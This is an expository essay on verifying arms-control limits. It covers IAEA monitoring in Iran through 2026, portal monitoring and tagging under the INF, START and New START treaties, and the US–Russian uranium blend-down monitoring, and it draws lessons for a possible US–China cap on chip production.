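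On 23 February 2021, Iran altogether stopped carrying out its JCPOA commitments and applying the Additional Protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras and other instruments kept recording, and Iran stored the data. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors would receive the recordings and could, in principle, use them to fill the gap in their monitoring.

After an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran removed four IAEA cameras from the site. In September, it let inspectors service equipment elsewhere but refused them entry to Karaj. The IAEA installed replacement cameras there in December. A month later, Iran moved the work to another site, and the IAEA moved its monitoring there too.

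In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran had all the JCPOA monitoring equipment removed. The agency therefore lost continuity of knowledge of the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium concentrate. It will not be able to restore that knowledge, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

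For four years, the IAEA knew fairly well how much enriched uranium Iran had declared, because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement still applied, but it knew much less about how many centrifuges Iran was making. In August 2024, inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the product after Iran removed it from the process. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) reports that they could no longer verify low-enriched uranium still inside the equipment, so a small part of the total rested on Iran's estimates.

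### Why a stock is hard to recount

Suppose an agreement limits a state to 12,000 centrifuges, and inspectors have verified 10,000. They then lose sight of a workshop that can make 200 a month. When they return 30 months later, the state may have made up to 6,000 more, so the true total is between 10,000 and 16,000.

Even if inspectors then counted every new machine, the range would still be 6,000 machines wide. Recounting every centrifuge at the declared sites would not rule out a hidden store. To narrow the range, inspectors would need other evidence, such as purchases of materials or reliable workshop records.

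A gap in monitoring does less harm when inspectors are looking for a banned item, because finding one at any time is enough. For example, two years after Iran cut back monitoring, inspectors at Fordow found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. Iran had to answer questions about the particles, even though inspectors had no complete record of its centrifuge production. But a gap can also weaken a ban, because a state could use unrecorded centrifuges in a secret weapons plant.

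The damage from a missed violation also depends on whether the cap applies to a stock or to annual production. If inspectors miss some of a chip factory's output in 2027, they can start a new count in January 2028. But if they miss the delivery of a scanner in 2027, that machine could add to hidden production every year until it wears out.

After a gap in inspections, a uranium total is easier to re-establish than a centrifuge count if inspectors had a recent, reliable uranium figure beforehand. Just before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium in all forms, nearly 49 times the mass of uranium the JCPOA had allowed. If inspectors return, they can measure what they find and ask Iran to account for the rest. They have no comparable starting figure for all the centrifuges and rotors Iran may have made unobserved.

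### Inspections in late 2026

The attacks also ended the IAEA's continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped most of its remaining inspections.

In June 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*). Inspectors could not confirm the US director of national intelligence's March testimony that Iran had not resumed enrichment, or the Iranian foreign minister's statement that the uranium was under rubble and that there was no plan to recover it.

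In the quarter before November, the agency inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the attacks had not damaged. It did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to a Reuters report that Al-Monitor published on 13 November. The IAEA had planned to inspect the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

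Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the disruption to inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA in February that attacks and threats made normal safeguards legally and practically unworkable.

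## The INF and START treaties: the same rivals under a ban and under a ceiling

Unlike the JCPOA, the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) bound both sides to the same limits and let each inspect the other, as a US–China chip cap would. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles. START I (1991) and New START (2010) put ceilings on long-range weapons that both sides kept. The rivals and many of the verification techniques stayed the same, so we can compare how those techniques worked under a ban and under a cap.

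| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| Permitted amount | No ground-launched missiles with a range of 500–5,500 km | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads |
| Warheads counted per missile | None permitted | A fixed number for each type of missile | The actual number on each missile |
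| Permanent inspectors at factory gates | Yes, for 13 years | Yes | No |

### Why a ban is easier to verify

In the conclusion of his 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Krass considered a freeze in which both superpowers ended all production, testing and deployment of nuclear weapon systems. He thought that satellites and other existing methods could verify it well. If the freeze instead let each side replace old weapons, factories and test ranges would stay open and new weapons would keep arriving at bases. Each side would then have to work out whether it was seeing a lawful replacement or an illegal addition. Krass concluded that a freeze with exceptions would be no easier to verify than other limits.

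Krass did not think this settled which treaty to sign. Under a complete freeze, the weapons would slowly become unreliable, so governments would in effect be agreeing to disarm, and he thought they were unlikely to do that.

The INF negotiators also had to decide whether to leave some missiles in place. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel planned US missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. Gottemoeller recounts in *Looking Back* (2007) that the State Department had favoured deploying some missiles in return for Soviet restraint. In 1986 the two sides provisionally agreed to keep 100 warheads each outside Europe, but in 1987 they settled on a worldwide ban. Gottemoeller, who later led the US team that negotiated New START, judged that the ban made the treaty easier to verify.

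To keep 100 warheads, each side would have needed trained crews, spare parts and repair workshops. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, point out that such lawful activity can hide extra weapons or support a sudden breakout. A complete ban removes that opportunity, but a chip cap would leave it in place because both countries would keep their factories, suppliers and repair crews.

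### Votkinsk: a banned missile and its lawful twin

Even the INF ban needed permanent inspectors, because of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and it went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside. Article VI of the treaty permitted such a resemblance for one stage only, and only if the two stages were not interchangeable. The missiles also travelled in closed canisters, so a satellite could not reliably tell a lawful SS-25 from an illegal SS-20.

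The two governments therefore agreed on *portal monitoring*, the permanent inspection of everything large enough to matter that leaves a plant. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk factory and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

The inspectors measured and weighed vehicles at the gate. Any vehicle too small or too light to carry an SS-20 stage could drive on. With larger loads, inspectors could measure the canister, and up to eight times a year they could look inside one. From 1990 they also took X-ray images through the canister walls. At Magna in Utah, Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a plant where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. They had similar rights to weigh and measure vehicles, and to look inside any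 that could hold a Pershing II stage.

The Votkinsk case suggests that Krass's argument holds best when no permitted item resembles the banned one. When one does, inspectors need close-range measurements even under a ban. Under a cap, even those measurements would not be enough, because an X-ray image cannot show whether an SS-25 is within the limit or over it.

The ban still simplified the inspectors' work in one respect, because they could judge each truck without knowing how many missiles the Soviet Union had in total.

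Under START I, inspectors used the portal at Votkinsk to count SS-25s. The treaty capped mobile missiles in storage as well as those in the field, so every new one that left the gate mattered. The running total works like a material balance in whole numbers:

Missiles now = missiles at the start + missiles leaving the factory − missiles fired in tests − missiles destroyed

If a state began with 300 missiles, built 30, fired 6 and destroyed 10, it should have 314. Like any material balance, this total would leave out missiles from a secret factory. Smith (2020), who had analysed New START for the Senate Intelligence Committee, writes in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that US inspectors at portals counted missiles from declared factories, while intelligence agencies looked for hidden production.

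Portal monitoring therefore works under a cap as well as under a ban, though the rules become more complicated. Gottemoeller notes that START's verification protocol ran to 500 pages. Monitoring a factory is also much easier than monitoring the places where an army keeps its weapons. Fetter and Garwin estimated that ten deployment areas with 100 mobile missiles each would need at least 2,000 km of fence with sensors, at perhaps a million dollars per kilometre.

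### Turning a cap into a ban

Once missiles are deployed, separate inspections reveal little about the total. Fetter and Garwin imagine inspectors who find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The country might have 120 missiles, or it might have 50 and have moved them between sites.

Their solution was to give every permitted item a *tag*, a mark or serial number that is hard to copy:

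1. The parties agree on exactly what counts as a limited weapon and how many each side may have.
2. The inspecting side makes one tag for each permitted weapon.
3. Inspectors, or the owner's staff, attach the tags to an essential part of each weapon soon after the treaty takes effect.
4. Inspectors visit sites and check the tags on the weapons they find.
5. If any weapon lacks a valid tag, the owner has broken the treaty.
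6. When the owner destroys a weapon, it returns the tag.

If each permitted missile must carry a tag, a cap of 200 missiles becomes a ban on untagged missiles. An inspector who finds one untagged missile can prove a violation without locating the other 200. The owner also has little reason to save tags for emergencies, because each unused tag leaves one more untagged missile for inspectors to find.

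Fetter and Garwin explain that a tag on a tank's fender would not work, because the owner could unbolt the fender and use it to get one tank after another past the inspectors. The turret would be a better place because it is hard to remove and makes up much of the tank's value. To keep the owner from copying the tag, inspectors could blow glitter into a layer of epoxy on the weapon and record the random pattern, much as ABACC does inside its seals.

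Owners would worry about tags too, since a transmitter hidden in one could guide an attack. Fetter and Garwin suggest that the inspecting side supply twice as many tags as needed, so that the owner could pick half at random and take them apart.

They also calculated how well inspectors could search for untagged missiles in the countryside. Suppose a state hides 100 of them in a deployment area, and each inspection covers 1% of the area. If a missile is in that 1%, inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it. Each missile therefore has a 0.2% chance of discovery per inspection. With four inspections a year for two years, the chance of finding at least one is:

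1 − 0.998^(100 × 8) ≈ 80%

In this calculation, inspectors who check every missile they come across have the same chance of finding an untagged one whether the state has 200 or 2,000 lawful, tagged missiles in the same area.

The chapter *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) applied the idea of tagging weapons to a planned treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which might have covered more than 140,000 weapons in 21 countries. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) revisited a variant called the buddy tag, which the owner keeps near the weapon instead of attaching it. During an inspection, the owner must produce one tag for every weapon at the site, so inspectors can check the number without touching the weapons.

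### What tags cannot do

Tags stop the owner from mixing hidden weapons with lawful ones, at least where inspectors have access, but they cannot reveal a hidden stockpile. A cheating state would need separate places to store, test and repair the untagged weapons, and more people would know about them.

A ban would still be harder to evade than a ceiling. Under a ceiling, but not under a ban, crews can train on lawful weapons and then use hidden ones of the same type, a difference Fetter and Garwin call "possibly decisive." A chipmaker's engineers could similarly keep their skills current in a declared factory before moving to a secret one.

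Inspectors would also probably never see an untagged missile. Krass took it as an axiom that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory, and Fetter and Garwin agreed that a cheating state would delay or refuse the inspection. The other side would then have to act on the refusal. Tags might make that harder, because the rest of the world might come to accept only a missing tag as proof of a violation.

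Tags also don't help when definitions are vague. If a scheme tagged soldiers with identity cards, an inspector might meet an armed man in uniform who had no card, and his government might say he was a customs officer.

### How many items to check

At a large site, inspectors may have time to check only some of the tags. If they choose at random, the chance of finding at least one untagged item is:

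P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

N is the number of items at the site, d is the number without a valid tag, and n is the number inspectors check. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction gives the chance that every item in the sample has a tag. For example, if 2 of 10 missiles are untagged and inspectors check 3, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain only tagged missiles. The chance of detection is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

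The table shows what happens when inspectors check 40 items in larger stocks.

| Tagged items | Untagged items | Chance that a sample of 40 includes an untagged one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 20% |
| 200 | 10 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 86% |

With the same number of checks, inspectors can detect a 5% excess about as easily in a stock of 2,000 as in a stock of 200, but a fixed excess of ten items becomes much harder to find as the lawful stock grows. If the parties to a cap cared only about large percentage violations, they could verify a very large stock with a modest number of inspections.

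Like any sampling at declared sites, these checks would miss untagged items in an undeclared warehouse.

### How New START counted

New START used serial numbers, notifications and inspections together. The treaty text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, set these ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
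- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

The third ceiling was meant to limit breakout, because a state with many spare launchers could quickly deploy more missiles.

Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left Votkinsk, and again when it arrived. American satellites could then look for the shipment. If inspectors later found a missile with an unlisted number, or a listed one at the wrong base, they could raise a specific discrepancy. The identifiers worked somewhat like Fetter and Garwin's tags, although a plain serial number is easier to copy than a random pattern in epoxy.

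Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at missile, submarine and air bases, where inspectors could check whether a chosen missile carried the declared number of warheads. The other eight covered sites without deployed weapons.

The parties counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, according to the U.S. State Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for American bombers, so the rule left most of them out of the total. Those weapons have been in storage since 1992, where they are much harder for inspectors to count than aircraft. Like the JCPOA's exemptions, the rule made the official total differ from the physical one.

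### The dispute over what New START left out

Smith argues that New START was much harder to verify than START I, mainly because it counted the actual warheads on each missile. START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, based on what that type had carried in flight tests. If a type counted as ten warheads, 50 such missiles counted as 500, even if some carried fewer. To check the total, the United States only had to count the missiles, and satellites could count all but the mobile ones.

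Under New START, inspectors had to see what was on a missile, and ten inspections a year covered only 2 to 3% of the force. Smith says that neither finding one missile with too many warheads nor finding no discrepancies would prove whether Russia had more than 1,550 warheads.

The first point is right, and finding one hidden machine under a cap of 100 poses the same difficulty. The second is logically true but understates what sampling can do. If Russia had declared too few warheads on 5% of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had about a 40% chance of finding a false declaration, and 30 would have had about a 79% chance. Russia would have faced that risk every year it cheated.

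Smith's proposed fix was to treat any difference between what a state declared and what inspectors found as a violation of the warhead limit. This works much like a tag. Inspectors would still not know the total, but one false entry would establish a breach.

He also warned about breakout. Since only actual warheads counted, both sides could keep missiles with empty spaces and store spare warheads to fill them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise its land-based force from 400 warheads to as many as 800, though this would take considerable time. It could realistically add another 400 to 500 to its submarines over many months and load its bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both sides loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double.

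Counting by capability would have limited this reserve, but it would also have counted undeployed warheads against each side's limit. Negotiators of a chip cap would face the same choice between counting a factory's capacity and counting its actual output.

Smith also complained that New START dropped the portal at Votkinsk and put no limit on mobile missiles in storage. Russia could lawfully build any number of spare missiles, and without a portal the United States could not reliably count them. Smith cites 1991 Defense Department testimony that the INF portal programme had cost the United States $12.4 million a year, which he thought was a small price.

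According to Smith, Gottemoeller replied that the portal was expensive and would not have caught the ground-launched cruise missile with which Russia broke the INF ban. Smith seems right to answer that portals were meant only to count declared weapons, not to catch secret ones. New START's other rules give its defenders a better reply. A missile came under the treaty as soon as it left the factory, notifications helped satellites follow it, and the ceiling on launchers limited how many missiles Russia could fire at once.

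These rules supported New START's limits on deployed weapons and launchers, but they would be weaker support for a cap on production. Notifications cover only the missiles that the owner decides to report, while an inspector at the gate can also see unreported ones. Smith adds that Russia could have built extra mobile launchers in ordinary-looking truck factories, so even compliance with the launcher limit was uncertain.

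In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored treaties from 0 to 100 on the number of their verification mechanisms, the depth of access and similar features. START I scored 58.69, and New START, which dropped the portal, scored only slightly lower, at 56.84. The INF Treaty, a ban, scored 53.74, slightly below both treaties with ceilings, which fits the idea that caps need more verification machinery. But the scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, and they describe the tools in a treaty, so they don't show whether inspectors could have established a particular total.

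### How large a violation matters

In the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, Ambassador Paul Nitze said the United States needed to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Secretary of State James Baker gave the same standard for START. Fetter and Oelrich, in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, consider this standard more realistic than trying to detect every violation.

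The IAEA's significant quantity is much stricter than the military standard and is the same for every state, whereas the military standard depends on what the other side has and how fast it can react. One extra warhead would hardly matter to a country with 1,550. Fetter and Oelrich argue that even in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a cheat would need several dozen to a hundred warheads to gain a military advantage. Many people would find that figure alarmingly high, and they accept that such a violation could be intolerable in the long run.

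| | Significant quantity | Militarily significant violation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fixed, such as 8 kg of plutonium | Depends on both sides' forces |
| Time allowed for detection | Based on how quickly a state could make bomb components | Based on how quickly the other side could respond |
| Who decides | The IAEA, for all states | Each government |

New START showed how much the choice of verification standard can matter. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the limit. By then there had been no inspections for more than two years, and the United States said it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout the year. It also said any excess earlier in 2022 was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. To enforce the cap exactly, the United States would have needed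 a count accurate to a single warhead, but to protect its security it needed only to rule out a large excess.

Krass thought military significance was the only standard that could keep a verification system working, because governments that treat every small breach as equally serious will wreck the agreement. But he saw that arguments about verification are often really about military doctrine, because people who believe a small numerical lead brings real power will call a small violation significant.

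### After New START

Both sides agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. It stopped sending data but promised to keep to the ceilings. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. Reciprocity had given both sides a reason to cooperate, but once Russia stopped, American retaliation removed what was left of the system.

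American intelligence could still detect large changes. In its report for 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*).

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its ceilings for another year, without verification. President Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for experts to work on a new, modernised treaty. The expiry left no legally binding limits on the two arsenals, and there were no active negotiations to replace those limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

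On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and their statement contained no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will join arms control. China has never accepted a treaty limit on its strategic nuclear weapons, so a chip cap with the United States would require it to accept a kind of verification it has not practised.

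The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's nuclear sites soon. It points to a proposal for states to count each other's launchers and bombers by satellite, with some cooperation from the state being observed. Putting cameras and sensors inside a rival's factory would be a bigger step than satellite counting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed Uppsala University data on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. They found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to check each other. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, so the United States and China would find few examples of two rivals monitoring each other remotely.

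## The US–Russian uranium purchase: measuring a flow inside a rival's plants

From 1999, American instruments ran continuously inside one Russian uranium plant, and by 2005 inside two more. They measured how much weapons uranium Russia was diluting into reactor fuel for sale to the United States. US officials called their access to the closed nuclear cities that housed the plants unprecedented, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

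In February 1993, the US and Russian governments signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*, which covers about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads. The last shipment left St Petersburg on 14 November 2013, according to The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013). *Looking Back: The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* (2013), by former Russian officials Alexander Pavlov and Vladimir Rybachenkov, reports that Russia had by then turned the 500 tonnes into about 15,200 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium and earned perhaps $17 billion.

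### From weapon parts to reactor fuel

Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium, which was about 90% uranium-235, with a much larger amount of uranium at 1.5%, called *blendstock*. For example, mixing 1 kg at 90% with 29 kg at 1.5% makes 30 kg at about 4.5%, which suits a power reactor.

The buyer could not determine the fuel's origin by examining it. Russia also had ordinary enrichment plants, so it could have sold fuel from those and kept its weapons uranium. American monitors therefore needed evidence that weapons uranium was going into the mixture.

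They could visit each of four plants up to six times a year, for up to five days at a time, after giving 30 working days' notice. At Novouralsk in the Urals they also had a permanent office from August 1996, where two to four monitors usually worked in two-month shifts and could enter the plant daily. The monitors followed the uranium through these steps:

1. Weapon parts arrived in sealed containers at Seversk or Ozersk. Monitors checked the seals and papers, then used a portable detector to confirm that highly enriched uranium was inside.
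2. After plant staff had taken a part out, monitors measured the container again to confirm that it was empty.
3. Staff cut the metal into chips and heated the chips to make an oxide. Monitors measured the enrichment of both and put American seals on the oxide canisters.
4. Staff turned the oxide into uranium hexafluoride gas. Monitors could measure the enrichment again before the gas went to the mixing point.

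Monitors expected to find no uranium in the empty container, so any left inside needed an explanation. In the other steps, they were looking for weapons uranium that was supposed to be there.

The portable detector counted gamma rays at an energy characteristic of uranium-235. For a thick, uniform piece of uranium, the count rises in proportion to the enrichment. If a standard enriched to 93% gives 9,300 counts in five minutes, a sample that gives 9,000 is about 90% enriched. A larger block of the same metal would give about the same count, so the detector could not show how much uranium there was. American monitors were not certified to work in the Russian plants, so Russian technicians operated the detectors while the Americans watched. The teams took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013).

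Monitors relied on the plants' accounting records for weights. According to *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Mastal, Benton and Glaser, 1999), monitors read and listed the forms at the plant, but the originals then went to the Russian atomic energy ministry, which checked them for secrets and had two months to send them on. If the ministry considered a form commercially sensitive, monitors could only copy figures from it by hand.

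Russia also had inspection rights. Its monitors visited American plants seven times from 1996 to 1998 to check that the fuel was not going into US weapons. Their access ended at the factories that made the fuel, so they could not follow it into the reactors.

### Measuring uranium through the wall of a pipe

At first, monitors had only occasional samples to show what was happening at the mixing point. At Novouralsk they could request four a year, and Russian technicians had taken and analysed 11 by October 1998. All 11 indicated that weapons-grade uranium was going into the mixture, but they gave no information about the days between samples.

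The blend-down monitoring system filled those gaps. It measured enrichment and flow in three pipes: one for weapons uranium, one for blendstock and one for the product. Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues (2005) explain how the flow monitor worked from outside the pipe in *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor and Its Implementation*.

Four small sources of californium-252 around the pipe gave off neutrons, which split some of the uranium-235 atoms in the gas. A shutter opened and closed every few seconds, so the fragments of the split atoms travelled down the pipe in bursts. Detectors downstream picked up their gamma rays. The delay gave the speed of the gas, and the strength of the signal gave the amount of uranium-235 in each metre of pipe:

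Uranium-235 flow = gas speed × uranium-235 per metre of pipe

If the bursts take 10 seconds to travel one metre, the gas is moving at 0.1 metres per second. With 4 g of uranium-235 in each metre of pipe, the flow is 0.4 g per second, or about 35 kg a day.

The system could also trace weapons uranium into the product. On the weapons uranium pipe, the shutter worked for ten minutes and then stayed closed for ten. If the same 20-minute pattern appeared in the product pipe, gas from the first pipe had reached it.

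| Plant | Installed | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk | January 1999 | February 1999 |
| Zelenogorsk | February 2003 | March 2003 |
| Seversk | October 2004 | February 2005 |

The first date of operation may be too early. In mid-1999, GAO found that the Novouralsk equipment measured enrichment accurately but still needed adjusting to measure flow, and that it was not yet in routine use. Once the Seversk system was running, the instruments covered all the blending under the deal.

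The designers allowed for an error of ±25% in the uranium-235 flow at both Seversk and Zelenogorsk (the specification GAO saw in 1999 gave 20%). The system did much better at Seversk, where its readings differed from the plant's own figures by 1.5% for the weapons uranium, 8.8% for the blendstock and 0.2% for the product.

Russia was diluting 30 tonnes of weapons uranium a year by then, containing about 27 tonnes of uranium-235. A measurement error of 25% would be 6.75 tonnes of uranium-235, or 270 significant quantities, and even an error of 1.5% would be about 16 significant quantities. No safeguards inspector would accept a measurement with either error as proof that nothing was missing.

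But the flow monitor was not the only evidence of quantity. The buyer knew how much product it had received, and with the three enrichments we can work out how much weapons uranium must have gone into it:

Weapons uranium = product × (product enrichment − blendstock enrichment) ÷ (weapons uranium enrichment − blendstock enrichment)

In a typical year, 900 tonnes of product at 4.4% enrichment, blended from 90% enriched uranium and 1.5% blendstock, would contain 900 × (4.4 − 1.5) ÷ (90 − 1.5), or about 29.5 tonnes, of the 90% material. If the blendstock were at 1.6%, the figure would fall to 28.5 tonnes. *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program* (Benton, Leich and DiSabatino, 2006) reports that American analysts compared plant operations with the annual deliveries.

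This system measured flow from outside the pipe. In 2026, the IAEA was still looking for a way to do this at enrichment plants. But the equipment at Seversk weighed about four tonnes, the plant had to fit wider pipes to strengthen the signal, and the neutron sources needed replacing about every two years. An enrichment plant with many pipes would need something smaller and more accurate.

Russia was also wary of American equipment. Before the first installation, a Russian delegation inspected a working system at a plant in Kentucky. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Zelenogorsk equipment arrived in 32 crates, which went through a 30-day security inspection. A Russian commission then had to certify the equipment. In early 1999, with the first system already in place, the two governments still disagreed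 about how the United States could remove and use the data, and what to do if the readings contradicted the plant's records. Rivals who put sensors in each other's chip factories would probably have the same arguments, and would do better to settle them before installation.

### What Russia kept out of sight

The monitors had no access to the four sites where Russia took warheads apart. They first encountered the uranium in closed containers, because the shapes of weapon parts were secret. Russia had agreed in 1996 to let them watch staff cut up the parts, but in 1999 the two sides were still negotiating how this would work. The United States suggested covering the parts with a shroud. The exact mix of isotopes was also secret, and Pavlov and Rybachenkov say this is why Russia refused to have the uranium diluted in the United States.

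Monitors could therefore establish that the metal was weapons-grade, but they could not see it come out of a warhead. The instruments at the mixing point could not show whether it had been in one, because weapons-grade uranium gives the same reading either way.

The monitoring also had gaps in time, because about a third of the shipments from 1995 to 1998 left before it had begun at the plants that made them. The US government accepted this because it wanted the uranium out of Russia quickly. In 1997 the government rejected one cylinder that did not meet the agreement's requirements, though the American company buying the fuel later paid for it under a separate contract.

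In October 1996, Russia agreed to improve access by allowing the portable detectors, the visits to the container stores and the continuous monitoring, in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries.

### How much was left?

By the end, the United States had good evidence that Russia had diluted a very large, known amount of weapons-grade uranium. It had no comparable evidence about the rest of Russia's stock, which follows another simple balance:

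Stock now = stock at the start + new production − amount diluted

Under the agreement, monitoring covered uranium only from the time Russia made it available for conversion until Russia had diluted it. As with Euratom in France, inspectors had no access to the military stock. If Russia had diluted 30 tonnes in a year and secretly made 10 tonnes more, monitors would have correctly reported 30, although the stock had fallen by only 20. Outsiders believed that Russia had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1988, but that belief did not come from this monitoring.

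The starting stock was uncertain too. GAO cites a US estimate of 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994, which would leave 770 after the deal. Pavlov and Rybachenkov cite Western estimates that about 700 tonnes would remain. The 70-tonne difference is about 2,500 significant quantities. Russia guarded its official figures so closely that when nationalists in its parliament attacked the deal in 1999, Rybachenkov, then representing the Foreign Ministry, defended it with the Western estimate.

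### Why a minimum is easier to verify

The 1993 agreement called for Russia to convert "no less than" 10 tonnes a year for five years and 30 tonnes a year after that, with contracts to set the exact amounts. It put no limit on what Russia could keep.

Suppose a state has promised to dilute at least 30 tonnes a year. Monitors confirm 18 tonnes at one plant and 13 at another, and never enter a third. They have verified 31 tonnes, so the state has kept its promise whatever happened at the third plant.

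If the state had instead promised to produce at most 30 tonnes, confirming a total of 29 would not prove compliance, just as confirming 97 machines did not prove compliance with a cap of 100. Monitors would also need access to the third plant and would have to establish that there was no fourth.

The state's incentives change as well. A state that has to reach a minimum wants monitors to see its contribution, because work they cannot confirm may earn it no credit and, in this case, no payment. Russia therefore had no reason to hide the dilution, which made the 30 working days' notice tolerable, even though inspectors under the Hexapartite approach needed access within two hours. Under a maximum, a state that wants to cheat gains from every plant the monitors miss.

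A state can still cheat on a minimum by claiming too much. Russia might have passed ordinary fuel off as diluted weapons uranium, or shown monitors the same container twice. Seals and enrichment measurements made both harder, and the 20-minute signal gave evidence that weapons uranium had reached the product pipe. None of these tools would have revealed a secret pipe or plant elsewhere, but verifying a minimum did not require that.

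If a chip agreement required each side to scrap 50 scanners, the owners would have good reason to bring out 50 machines and let inspectors watch. Inspectors would still have to check that the machines were complete and working, so that neither side got credit for scrapping junk. The scrapping would show that each side had 50 fewer machines than it would otherwise have had, but not that either side's total was under a cap.

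### The plutonium reactors

In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed an agreement on the reactors that had made plutonium for their weapons. The United States had shut all 14 of its reactors and Russia ten of its 13, and both promised never to restart them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign Agreements On Plutonium-Production Reactors*. The other three Russian reactors also supplied heat and electricity to two Siberian cities. Russia was to convert them by the end of 2000 to stop them making weapon-grade plutonium, and until then it could not use their new plutonium in weapons.

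A White House fact sheet, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997), describes the checks.

| Check | Compared with | Zero baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and other devices on shut reactors | No operation | Yes |
| Fuel samples and discharge monitors at converted reactors | No weapon-grade plutonium produced | Yes |
| Tags and seals on stored plutonium | The declared containers, with none opened or removed | Only for unexplained loss |
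| Measurements of randomly chosen containers | The declared material, which had to be weapon-grade and newly made | No |

Inspectors at a shut reactor only had to check whether it had run, while at the store they had to track a lawful stock that was still growing. They checked the stored plutonium's age and quality because Russia could otherwise have substituted older or lower-quality material and kept the new plutonium for weapons.

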